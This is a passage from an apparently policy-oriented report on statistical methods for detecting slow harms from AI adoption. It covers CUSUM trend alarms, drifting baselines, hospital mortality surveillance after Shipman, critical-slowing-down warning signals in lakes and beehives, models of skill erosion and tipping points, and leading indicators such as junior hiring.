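| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

A rule that requires a reading three standard deviations above the baseline fires in month 30, when the measure has moved twice as far.

Noise narrows this gap, because a random high reading can cross the three-standard-deviation limit early. With typical noise, the basic chart has a better than even chance of firing by month 19, and the CUSUM does by month 15 at the latest. A lead of at least four months is still useful, but much shorter than the 15 months in the noise-free example.

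The advantage also depends on the size of the change. JMP, which makes statistical software, gives the average number of readings before each rule fires after a sudden shift that then persists:

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Basic chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Analysts usually set $k$ to half the shift they most want to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The basic chart detects very large jumps slightly faster. A monitor can run both rules on the same data, but this produces some extra false alarms.

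### Watching a hundred indicators

JMP's figures include alarms for both rises and falls. A monitor set to detect only rises gives half as many false alarms. With monthly readings and no real change, the basic chart would give a false alarm about every 62 years and the CUSUM about every 78 years. The CUSUM detects small changes sooner without giving more false alarms.

With 100 indicators, however, a false alarm occurs about every seven months under the basic chart and every nine months under the CUSUM. To get no more false alarms from all 100 than from one, a regulator has to raise the basic chart's limit from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations and the CUSUM's $h$ from 5 to about 9.6. In the noise-free example, the basic chart then fires in month 42 instead of 30, and the CUSUM in month 19 instead of 15. The CUSUM is delayed much less because its total grows faster as the drift continues.

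The trust an alarm deserves also depends on how often things really get worse. At the original settings, 100 CUSUMs produce about 13 false alarms in ten years. If they also detect 50 real changes in that time, about a fifth of the alarms are false. If only one real change occurs and they detect it, 13 of the 14 alarms are false. Statisticians call the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate.

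### How a moving baseline hides a drift

All these examples use a fixed baseline. A dashboard that instead compares each month with the average of the previous 12 has the same weakness as the helpline that reset its alarm every year. If the measure drifts upward by 0.1 standard deviations a month, that average is always 6.5 months behind, so the gap never exceeds 0.65 standard deviations, even after ten years, when the measure is 12 standard deviations above its starting point.

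A limit of three standard deviations would then fire only by chance. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ would eventually fire, in month 42, because the gap of 0.65 is slightly above the allowance. With a drift of 0.07 a month, the gap would settle at about 0.46, below the allowance, and the CUSUM would never fire. With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM would detect a drift of 0.07 a month in month 19.

People also move their baselines without meaning to. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The next generation started from a smaller stock, so nobody saw the whole decline. Pauly wanted fisheries science to use old accounts of catches, even anecdotes.

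Something similar could easily happen with professional skills. A doctor who trained after the hospital bought its scan-reading software has only known colleagues who use it, and may think those colleagues' unaided performance is normal. If the hospital asks its senior staff every few years whether skills have declined, they may report little change each time.

### Shipman and the Bristol heart surgery

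The British family doctor Harold Shipman killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. The deaths were on record in both cases, but seeing the pattern required comparing them with the number expected.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, went back through the records to see when an alarm could have fired. Their test is a close relative of the CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the evidence for one explanation, such as a death rate twice as high as expected, over another, such as a normal death rate. "Risk-adjusted" means that the expected number of deaths allows for differences between patients, such as age. In a simple version that looks for a doubling, each year changes the total by

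$$O \ln 2 - E$$

where $O$ is the number of deaths and $E$ is the number expected. If a doctor's patients should have 20 deaths a year, 20 deaths lower the total by about 6, and 35 raise it by about 4.

| Patients | Years | When the alarm could have fired |
|---|---|---|
| Shipman's patients aged 65 and over | 1979–1997 | 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the comparison |
| Babies under one who had heart surgery at Bristol | 1984–1995 | After the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out |
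| Adults whom a team of London heart surgeons operated on | Not stated in the summary | No significant deviation |

The two possible alarm dates for Shipman are 12 years apart, even with the same test. At the end of 1985, most of his victims were still alive, while an alarm in 1997 would have come only about a year before his arrest. The choice of data and comparison mattered far more than any detail of the formula. The Bristol date also suggests that national figures for comparison were missing.

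These dates come from people who already knew which doctor and which hospital to examine. A real system would have had to monitor every doctor and hospital. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a feasibility study of such monitoring, which the public inquiry into Shipman commissioned from a team at Imperial College London. The team could link the necessary records only from 1993 onwards. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team allowed for differences it could not measure and for the number of doctors being monitored.

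Of 1,009 doctors, 12 crossed the alarm level between 1993 and 1999, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. At that rate, the system would have flagged nearly 300 innocent people among all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such alarms for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

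According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into baby deaths at a hospital in Chester, this system would have flagged Shipman an estimated 18 months before anyone raised concerns. This figure is more realistic than the 13 years between 1985 and his arrest because it is based on records that someone could have assembled. The same evidence includes the caveat that the alarm alone would not have shown that he was a murderer.

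### Trend alarms in English hospitals

English regulators have used CUSUMs on live hospital data since 2007. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system that could scan around 200,000 series at once, one for each combination of patient group and hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). They chose an alarm level that, in their experience, generally kept the false discovery rate below 10%. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

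*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a parallel system at Imperial College generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. The system's alarm level gives each series a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. With 122 patient groups and about 150 trusts, that works out at about 18 false alarms a year, out of about 90 alerts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* likewise estimates that chance alone could explain one alert in five.

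Both systems flagged Mid Staffordshire, a trust where an official investigation later found sustained excess deaths and serious organisational failures. The alerts began in mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in how it coded its records, and the investigation began in March 2008.

It is harder to say how useful the typical alert was. Cecil and colleagues examined 154 alerts that the regulator pursued. In 69% of these cases, trusts found care they could improve, and in 25% they found failings that might have affected patients. But the study has no comparison group of trusts without alerts, and a reviewer who reads two dozen sets of notes at any hospital may well find something to improve.

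The regulator's separate inspection programme did have such a comparison, because it inspected some trusts at random as well as those that looked risky. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts in the high-risk group had wrongly declared themselves compliant with 26% of the standards checked, compared with 13% for trusts chosen at random. An AI regulator could make the same kind of comparison by also investigating a few randomly chosen indicators that have not triggered an alarm.

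An improvement after an alert also does not show that the response worked. The risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert, but the letter notifying the trust typically went out 15 weeks after the alarm level was crossed. Alarms tend to fire after a run of bad luck, and luck usually returns to normal by itself (regression to the mean).

The National Health Service now also uses a CUSUM for maternity care. NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide* describes amber and red levels, which correspond to 95% and 99% confidence that a signal is not due to chance. Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies* reports that the system would have detected signals at several units with serious failures, including East Kent and Nottingham. As with Shipman, a test on known failures doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise. The chart also compares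 each unit with the national rate. If the health service updates that rate regularly, the chart could miss a slow decline across the whole country, just as the test on pooled reports misses a harm that affects every group equally.

### Groundwater: acting before the limit

The European Union's *Directive 2006/118/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually known as the Groundwater Directive, combines a trend test with a threshold. It requires countries to identify and reverse rising pollution in groundwater at risk. Early action matters because water can take years or decades to seep through the soil, so pollution may keep rising long after its source has gone.

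The European Union defines a "significant and sustained upward trend" as a statistically and environmentally significant increase that countries need to reverse. Countries look for these trends using a statistical method such as regression, which fits a line through the readings from each monitoring point. They must repeat the analysis at least every six years and sample often enough to distinguish a trend from natural variation.

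Measures to reverse the trend normally start when the pollutant reaches 75% of the legal limit. For a single pesticide, with a limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre, that is 0.075 micrograms per litre. Countries must start earlier if that is necessary to prevent serious damage cost-effectively. They can start later if the pollution is rising slowly enough and is easy enough to reverse. Kruger's managers adjusted their fire limit midway, but a country cannot change its starting point during the six-year planning cycle.

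The directive also guards against false trends caused by better instruments, a problem that AI monitors share. Suppose a laboratory can measure a pesticide only above 0.04 micrograms, then buys an instrument that can measure down to 0.01. If an analyst recorded every reading too low to measure as half the instrument's limit, the recorded level would fall from 0.02 to 0.005 even though the water had not changed. For most pollutants, the directive therefore requires analysts to use half of the highest limit in the whole series for such readings, which here is 0.02.

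The legal duty to detect trends leaves much of the method open, so countries asked for clarification on a range of issues. The European Commission's *Guidance document N°18* gave recommendations on assessing groundwater status and trends, and the Commission's *Technical report on trends* later added case studies from places such as Wallonia and Slovenia. This history doesn't show how many breaches the rule has prevented. That would be hard to establish, because a pollutant that is still rising ten years after farmers stopped using it may only reflect what they sprayed earlier.

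### What breaks trend alarms for AI

Short records are the first obstacle to using a CUSUM for AI harms, because the method needs an accurate baseline. The average of 12 monthly readings typically misses the true average by about 0.29 standard deviations. If the baseline is 0.25 standard deviations too low, ordinary months look slightly worse than normal on average, and JMP's figures imply that the average time to a false alarm falls from 78 years to about 12 years.

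Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases of the drug-resistant infection MRSA in one year and 23 the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target three years running, mostly because the baseline year had been low by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who describe this case, recommend averaging several periods or, if only one is available, using a statistical adjustment that moves unusual baselines towards the average of similar organisations. An AI regulator could make this adjustment by pooling data from several assistants.

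News stories, product changes and holidays move the result no matter how many users there are, so a CUSUM that allowed only for chance would fire constantly. The standard deviation has to come from the actual variation between weeks. Even then, false alarms are more frequent than the standard tables suggest, because neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other.

As with OpenAI's figures, replacing a classifier can change the measured rate of harm even if the actual rate stays the same. Suppose the old classifier flags 0.070% of conversations in June and its replacement flags 0.091% in July. If the new classifier flags 0.090% of the June conversations, nearly all of the apparent rise came from the switch. A developer could securely keep a sample of old conversations for re-scoring, from users who agree to it. If it cannot keep any text, it can run both classifiers on new conversations for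 a few months before retiring the old one.

A classifier that is never updated may also gradually miss more cases as people's language changes. Human ratings of a small random sample each month would help reveal this. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn babies' health scores, recommends checking the accuracy of the data first when an alarm fires.

A new AI model is different, because it may change the harm itself. The developer should mark its release on the chart but keep the old baseline. If the developer restarts the alarm with each new model, say every six months, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a month will bring the CUSUM to only 0.1 before the next restart, so the alarm will never fire, for much the same reason as with the 12-month moving average.

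Seasonal changes can also set off false alarms. If students rely on assistants more during term, a CUSUM might fire every autumn. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the seasonal pattern, but it makes the drift in the example look like a constant gap of 1.2 standard deviations. It is better to estimate the usual pattern from a fixed set of early years and subtract it from later readings, though this requires at least two years of data.

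The hardest problem is drift that began before monitoring did. A CUSUM can still detect the change if it continues, but it cannot show how much had already changed, and it will miss a decline that levelled off before monitoring began. Analysts can test the baseline period for a trend before they adopt it as the baseline. They can also look for older evidence, as Pauly suggested for fish, or compare people who use AI heavily with similar people who hardly use it. If the imaginary hospital kept the results of a reading test from before it bought its software, it could give today's doctors the same scans and compare the results.

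## Statistical warning signs of an abrupt shift

Threshold triggers and trend alarms can fire only if the measure they track changes. Some systems hardly change while the pressure on them builds, and then shift abruptly. For these, ecologists and climate scientists have developed early-warning signals, which are statistical patterns in how a measure fluctuates around its normal level. If such signals worked for AI's social effects, a regulator could learn that a profession was becoming unstable while its average performance still looked fine.

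### Why a turbid lake stays turbid

A shallow lake can be clear or turbid, and each state maintains itself. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place and use up nutrients, which keeps algae scarce and lets light reach the plants. In a turbid lake, algae block the light, so the plants cannot grow back and nothing holds the mud down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list similar pairs of states in coral reefs, rangelands and forests.

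Suppose farms release a little more phosphorus into a clear lake every year. The plants cope until the concentration reaches 100 micrograms per litre (the numbers here are made up), and the water looks almost as clear at 95 as it did at 50. Just above 100, some plants die back, more algae grow, less light gets through and more plants die, until the lake turns cloudy within a season or two. Ecologists call 100 the tipping point and the change a critical transition, which is an abrupt shift to a different stable state after a slow change in conditions.

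Cutting phosphorus back to 95 does not clear the water, because the algae still shade out any new plants. The lake clears only when the concentration drops below, say, 40. Between 40 and 100 both states are stable, and the lake's history determines which one it is in. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is one way for a harm to become structural. It also makes late action harder. Holding phosphorus at 99 would have prevented the shift, but reversing it requires the farms to cut phosphorus by 60%.

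### Why recovery slows down

At 50 micrograms, the clear lake recovers quickly from a storm that stirs up the mud. At 95 it still recovers, but slowly, because the plants have little light to spare. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that any continuous model slows down in this way as it approaches such a tipping point. The effect is known as critical slowing down, and a very simple model shows how it changes the data:

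$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is how far the measure is from its normal level in month $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock with variance $\sigma^2$. The number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that remains the next month. As the forces that restore the lake weaken, $\phi$ approaches 1.

If $\phi$ is 0.5, a shock of size 10 shrinks to 5 after a month and to 0.3 after five months. If $\phi$ is 0.9, it shrinks to 9 after a month, and 5.9 is still left after five. Old shocks therefore pile up on top of new ones, which makes the measure vary more. Each new shock is independent of the current deviation, so the two variances add up:

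$$\text{Var}(x_{t+1}) = \phi^2\,\text{Var}(x_t) + \sigma^2$$

While $\phi$ stays the same, the variance settles at a constant value $V$. Putting $V$ on both sides gives $V = \phi^2 V + \sigma^2$, and so

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

| $\phi$ | Share of a shock left after five months | Months until half is gone | Variance, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.0 | 1.33 |
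| 0.7 | 17% | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 69 | 50.3 |

In this model, $\phi$ is also the correlation between one month's reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. An analyst can therefore estimate it from ordinary fluctuations, without waiting for a storm and timing the recovery. The two standard early-warning signals are a rise in this autocorrelation and a rise in variance. In a simulated animal population, Scheffer and colleagues found that heavier harvesting raised the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

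A rise in variance is ambiguous by itself, because the shocks may have grown. If $\phi$ stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original $\sigma^2$, almost the same as if $\phi$ had risen to 0.9. Larger shocks would leave the autocorrelation at 0.5, though, so it makes sense to check both measures.

### How analysts compute the signals

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for detecting early warnings of critical transitions in time series*, describe a range of indicators. The usual procedure for autocorrelation and variance has three steps:

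1. Subtract the long-term trend and any seasonal pattern, leaving only the fluctuations.
2. Choose a window, for example half the record, and calculate the variance and autocorrelation inside it. Move the window forward by one reading and repeat until the end of the record.
3. Test whether the results rise over time, usually with Kendall's $\tau$. This looks at every pair of windows, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. A steady rise gives 1, and no trend gives about 0.

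Each step involves choices that can change the result. If the analyst removes too little of the trend, neighbouring readings look alike only because they lie on the same slope, which produces false autocorrelation. Removing too much can erase the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. A short window gives erratic estimates, while a long one mixes old conditions with new.

The trend test has a more serious flaw, which Boettiger and Hastings describe in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). The standard significance test for Kendall's $\tau$ assumes independent results, but neighbouring windows overlap. If each window covers 50 months, neighbours share 49 of them, so one strange month affects 50 results in a row and can create an apparent trend. With enough data, the test will be significant even without a real signal. Filling gaps in a record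 by interpolation also adds artificial autocorrelation.

Their alternative is to fit two models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system steadily losing stability. They simulate 500 new records from each, fit both models to each simulated record, and check how often the results would mislead them. This gives the rates of false alarms and missed warnings for that amount of data. They find that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that comparing the two models directly can do better.

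### From one lake to nine

The best evidence for the signals comes from an experiment that deliberately tried to cause an abrupt shift in a lake. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished shifting.

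This is valuable evidence because few field studies of whole ecosystems have a comparison lake. But the researchers knew which lake they were altering and roughly what would happen to it. The signals also appeared a year before the shift ended, when the food web was already reorganising, so they didn't give a year's warning before the shift began.

Results from simpler systems are encouraging too. Dakos and colleagues cite slower recovery in lasers, chemical reactions and plankton, and rising autocorrelation before abrupt changes in the ancient climate. But as Boettiger and Hastings point out, researchers mostly tested the signals on systems they already knew were approaching a transition, so the tests can reveal missed warnings but not false alarms.

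O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore included records with no transition. They used plankton counts from nine lakes around the world and first checked which lakes had gone through a critical transition. To qualify, a change had to be abrupt, follow a small change in conditions, leave two distinct clusters of values and show signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton communities (one plant and one animal community per lake) qualified. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way.

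This left 44 series that went through a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, O'Brien and colleagues removed trends and seasonal patterns in whichever way gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that shifted, so the results probably overstate how well the methods work. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct classification, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
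|---|---|---|
| Several series together, using all data so far | 59% (38–77%) | 71% (47–87%) |
| One series, using all data so far | 57% (37–75%) | 67% (45–84%) |
| One series, moving window | Close to 50% | 29% (14–51%) |
| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | About 41% | About 41% |

Every interval in the table includes 50%, which is what tossing a coin would give. Combining several series helped a little. The moving window, the classic method, did worst on yearly data.

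One version of EWSNet detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but it also gave false alarms for 80% of the series without a transition. At those rates, it would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones across 44 series with a transition and 242 without. An alarm would raise the probability of a real transition from 15% to 17%.

O'Brien and colleagues did not fine-tune EWSNet for each lake, even though its developers recommend it. They also treated signals from individual kinds of plankton as evidence about the whole community, but some kinds probably reveal a coming shift much better than others. Better results may be possible for a well-understood lake, but someone who understands a lake that well could also build a model of it, and might learn more from the model.

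### Ten beehives

Honeybee colonies can collapse within a year or two of infestation by a parasitic mite. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether the temperature inside a hive could warn of this. They asked separately whether a signal should exist, whether anyone could detect it, and whether it would predict a collapse.

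In all three mathematical models of a bee colony that they examined, rising mortality eventually leads to a tipping point with critical slowing down.

Detecting the signal was much harder. In simulations that covered one year, variance and autocorrelation never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. In simulations of 10,000 days, the signals became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, by which time an infested colony would probably be dead.

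A test of whether the signals predict collapse used records from ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were infested and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. The scores below give the chance that an indicator ranks a collapsing hive as more at risk than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

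| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation rose in many of the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in healthy hives too. Mean temperature did slightly better. Bees keep a healthy hive at around 35°C in summer, so a falling temperature can mean that the colony is weakening, but it can also mean that autumn has arrived. At the alarm level that best separated collapsed from healthy hives, mean temperature eventually set off an alarm in all ten hives in the detailed data.

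The study covers only ten hives, and Proverbio and colleagues warn against relying on the exact scores. If each hive counts as one observation, an indicator with no predictive value would typically score about 0.19 above or below 0.5 by chance, and every score in the table is closer to 0.5 than that. The study therefore can't show that the mean is better than variance, or that either is worthless. The simulations are stronger evidence against the method because they don't depend on the number of hives.

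Studies of people are more relevant to the effects of AI. Scheffer and colleagues report that variance rises before epileptic seizures. Opinion seems divided in psychiatry. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites one paper that proposes critical slowing down as a personal warning signal for depression, and another that urges caution about using such signals for mental illness. Patients can at least rate their mood several times a day, which gives much more frequent data than most social statistics.

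### Shifts without signals and signals without shifts

Critical slowing down occurs only if pressure weakens a system gradually. A flood of fertiliser could turn the lake turbid overnight at a phosphorus level of 60, long before recovery had slowed noticeably. A chance run of bad storms can also tip a system early. If the pressure rises fast enough, the system passes its tipping point before anyone has enough data to see a trend.

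Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite research that found these signals before gradual changes as well as abrupt ones. They add that in some models recovery speeds up before a transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

A poorly chosen measure can hide the warning signal until shortly before the shift. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, study a measure that mixes the unstable part of a system with unrelated fluctuations. Suppose the variance of the unstable part quadruples from 1 to 4, while the unrelated fluctuations contribute a constant 20. The total variance rises only 14%, from 21 to 24, which is easy to miss. An analyst who overlooks the unrelated fluctuations will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

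Warning signs can also fail to appear when systems are linked. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow "upstream" system that puts pressure on a faster "downstream" one. In some cases, a useful warning appeared in the upstream system but not in the downstream one.

Something like this could happen in medicine. Suppose medical schools lose the ability to teach students to read scans unaided, and hospitals depend on the schools for doctors who can work when the software fails. Pressure on the schools might build for 20 years before their teaching collapses within two. A hospital would have plenty of skilled recruits until the collapse began, so its own data would look stable until then. Any warning from the hospital would come during those last two years, so a regulator would do better to monitor the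 schools.

### Could AI adoption have a tipping point?

Nobody seems to have tested these signals on real data about AI adoption. But several researchers have built theoretical models of adoption, and some of these models have tipping points much like the lake's.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a group of people who each work either with AI or without it. Their skill grows with unaided practice and fades with reliance on AI, and they tend to copy colleagues who do better. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which reaches at most 1 for an expert, while AI-assisted work has a fixed value $b$ for everyone.

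If $b$ rises slowly from a low level, few people use AI at first, and then adoption jumps. In one set of simulations, adoption passed 50% when $b$ reached 0.86. When $b$ then fell slowly, adoption stayed high and dropped below 50% only at 0.45, another example of hysteresis. This happened because the people who might have gone back to working alone had lost the skill to do it well.

Even a temporary advantage can leave a population reliant on AI after the advantage ends. Lambiotte temporarily raised $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any run, but a 17-week boost left the population reliant on AI in every run. The theory predicts rising variance and autocorrelation under slow pressure, so it gives no reason to expect them before a shift caused by a sudden price cut.

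*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) also finds a threshold in its model, beyond which the loss of human capability reinforces itself and becomes irreversible.

Whether a tipping point exists at all depends on conditions that nobody has measured well. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, include a force that restrains adoption: AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive, and so less valuable, as more people use similar tools. They find that a tipping point can exist only if

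$$\frac{b_h(1-\eta)}{1+\rho} - c > 8m$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $b_h$ is the value of expert work without AI.
- $\eta$ is the lowest level to which skill can fall, where 1 is full expertise.
- $c$ is how much value AI-assisted work loses if everyone uses AI.
- $m$ is how often people switch their way of working at random.
- $\rho$ is how fast skills change, compared with how fast people change their way of working.

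In one of the main examples, $b_h$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0, $c$ is 0.25 and $m$ is 0.002, so a tipping point requires $\rho$ to be below about 2.8. If an unpractised skill halves in three months, the tipping point disappears when people's choices are so persistent that what someone does today still helps predict what they will do a year later. With choices that persistent, people who work without AI stay skilled, so working without it remains attractive. If people switch every few weeks, nobody stays an expert for long, and the population can tip.

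The models are deliberately simple, and Lambiotte did not calibrate his against data. They make a tipping point plausible for some kinds of work, but don't show that any real profession has one. Lambiotte has published his code, as have Frigerio and colleagues, so it would take little work to simulate a slow rise in the benefit of AI and check whether variance or autocorrelation rises before adoption jumps. If neither did, even in these simple models, a regulator could ignore both signals.

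### The other conditions for a useful warning

Ashwin and colleagues list four requirements for a skilful warning. The pressure must change much more slowly than the system recovers, random noise must be small, analysts must be able to estimate the system's stability reliably, and the trend in stability must continue long enough to extrapolate. AI's social effects meet most of these requirements poorly.

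The pressure from AI is rising quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans who use a chatbot each week grew sevenfold in two years. In Lambiotte's model, when the benefit of AI rises that fast, most people switch only after the tipping point has passed. If people decide weekly and the benefit rises over about two years, the low-adoption state stops being stable at $b = 0.82$, but adoption doesn't pass 50% until $b$ reaches 1.11. A person's skill may fade over weeks or months, so it could perhaps keep pace with changes in AI. But professions and schools take years to adjust, and companies release new models every few months.

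Trends are also hard to extrapolate when the pressure behind them keeps changing. A new model, a price cut or a school ban can reverse that pressure or double it within a month. An analyst might correctly find that a profession has been losing stability for two years and still be unable to tell whether this will continue.

The records are short because ChatGPT has been public for only about four years, which allows at most 48 monthly readings. When an analyst estimates $\phi$ from $n$ readings, the typical error is about $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/n}$. If $\phi$ rose from 0.5 in the first 24 months to 0.7 in the last 24, the rise would be smaller than the typical error in the comparison, about 0.23. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would be just large enough to detect, but by then the system may be close to tipping. Daily readings would help, although less than their number suggests, because consecutive days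 largely repeat the same information.

Yearly surveys would be nearly useless for this purpose. If $\phi$ is 0.5 a month, the correlation between readings a year apart is almost zero, and even if $\phi$ is 0.9, that correlation is only 0.28. Dakos and colleagues note that many sampling schemes deliberately avoid autocorrelation, which is sensible for estimating an average but removes the information these signals are based on.

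A record must also be consistent, and early-warning signals are even more sensitive to changes in measurement than a CUSUM is. Suppose a developer estimates the share of dependent users from a random sample each month, then quadruples the sample. The variance due to sampling falls by 75%, which could hide a real loss of stability. A noisier classifier would raise the variance even if users had not changed.

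The obvious variables to monitor, such as the share of people using AI and the population's average skill, fail even in theory. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. The same amount of skill mattered about three times as much in people who worked without AI, because colleagues could see them doing well and copy them, while AI users' skills were fading.

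Adoption rates and average test scores would therefore not show the difference. A hospital would have to test unaided reading separately among doctors who still practise it and doctors who rely on the software. Few employers are likely to have such data, let alone several years of it.

A more direct approach would be to cause a small disturbance and time the recovery, which Scheffer and colleagues describe as the most straightforward use of critical slowing down. The hospital could switch off its software for one day every quarter, with a safe backup, and record how long its doctors take to regain their normal speed and accuracy without it. A recovery that takes longer each year would be a reason to worry whether or not the theory of tipping points applies. Establishing a trend would take years, but the hospital would learn something useful from the first test.

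### Harms that never tip

Many slow harms have no tipping point, so even perfect early-warning signals would miss them. Purely additive harms, such as the dropped medical treatments in the first section, never become self-sustaining, so there is no reason for the system to recover more slowly as they grow.

Widespread loss of skill can also happen without an abrupt shift. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the tipping point disappears when people keep the same way of working for a long time, but AI users still lose their skills. As AI becomes more useful, adoption rises smoothly, and the population can divide into a skilled minority and a large group that depends on AI. A regulator watching for signs of an abrupt shift might see nothing unusual throughout.

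The absence of warning signs therefore does not rule out an abrupt shift. There may be no tipping point, or the data may be too short, too noisy or too far removed from the problem to reveal one. A rise in variance and autocorrelation could justify a closer look, but regulators should not relax a threshold or switch off a trend alarm just because no rise has appeared.

The method can even discard the evidence of a gradual harm. Suppose the hospital's rate of missed tumours rises steadily by one percentage point a year, with the same small fluctuations around that line. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would eventually raise an alarm, but an analyst looking for early-warning signals would first subtract the trend, then find that the remaining fluctuations looked stable.

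## Leading indicators: measuring what comes before the harm

Leading indicators depend on knowing how a harm comes about, while statistical warning signs require little of that knowledge. To find a leading indicator, a regulator writes out the steps by which AI use could lead to the harm, then measures an early one.

### Writing out the causal chain

For the imaginary hospital, the chain might look like this:

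1. Software takes over more of the scan-reading.
2. Doctors read fewer scans without it.
3. Their unaided skill declines.
4. The hospital runs out of people who can teach unaided reading.
5. The software fails or makes mistakes that nobody notices, and tumours go untreated.

An alarm on an early step gives more warning but is less reliable, because the later steps may not follow. If each step leads to the next 80% of the time, a change at step 1, four steps before the harm, ends in harm 41% of the time, and a change at step 3, two steps before it, does so 64% of the time.

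It helps to separate indicators of pressure (how much work is moving to AI), of weakening (what people have stopped doing or learning) and of remaining capacity (whether they could still do the work without AI):

| | Pressure | Weakening | Remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Share of scans read with software | Unaided scans per trainee | Tumours missed on a day without software |
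| **Law firm** | Share of contracts that AI drafts | Junior posts filled | Quality of a contract drafted without AI |
| **Public office** | Share of cases in which a program makes a recommendation | Time officials spend on each case | Share of planted errors that officials reject |

Pressure is usually the easiest to measure, since AI companies already record how people use their products. But it rises just as much when AI is only doing good. Remaining capacity is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but someone has to test it deliberately. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to.

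### What an indicator has to do

A good leading indicator changes before the harm does, changes when the harm is on its way, and stays still when it isn't. The last condition is easy to forget. The number of chatbot users, for example, is a poor indicator because since 2022 it has risen before good outcomes as well as bad ones.

Suppose a regulator follows 20 hospitals, and unaided skill declines at nine of them. Unaided practice fell beforehand at eight of those nine, and also at four of the 11 hospitals where skill held up. A regulator could use that fall as a warning, even with one missed decline and four false alarms. Software use rose before all nine declines, but it is useless as a warning because it rose at the other 11 hospitals too.

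### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best data on an early step come from the labour market. Many professions train people by giving them routine work. If AI does that work and firms stop hiring juniors, there will be fewer experienced people 10 or 15 years later to check the AI or take over from it. A fall in junior hiring is an early sign of that shortage, although the young people who can't find jobs have already been harmed.

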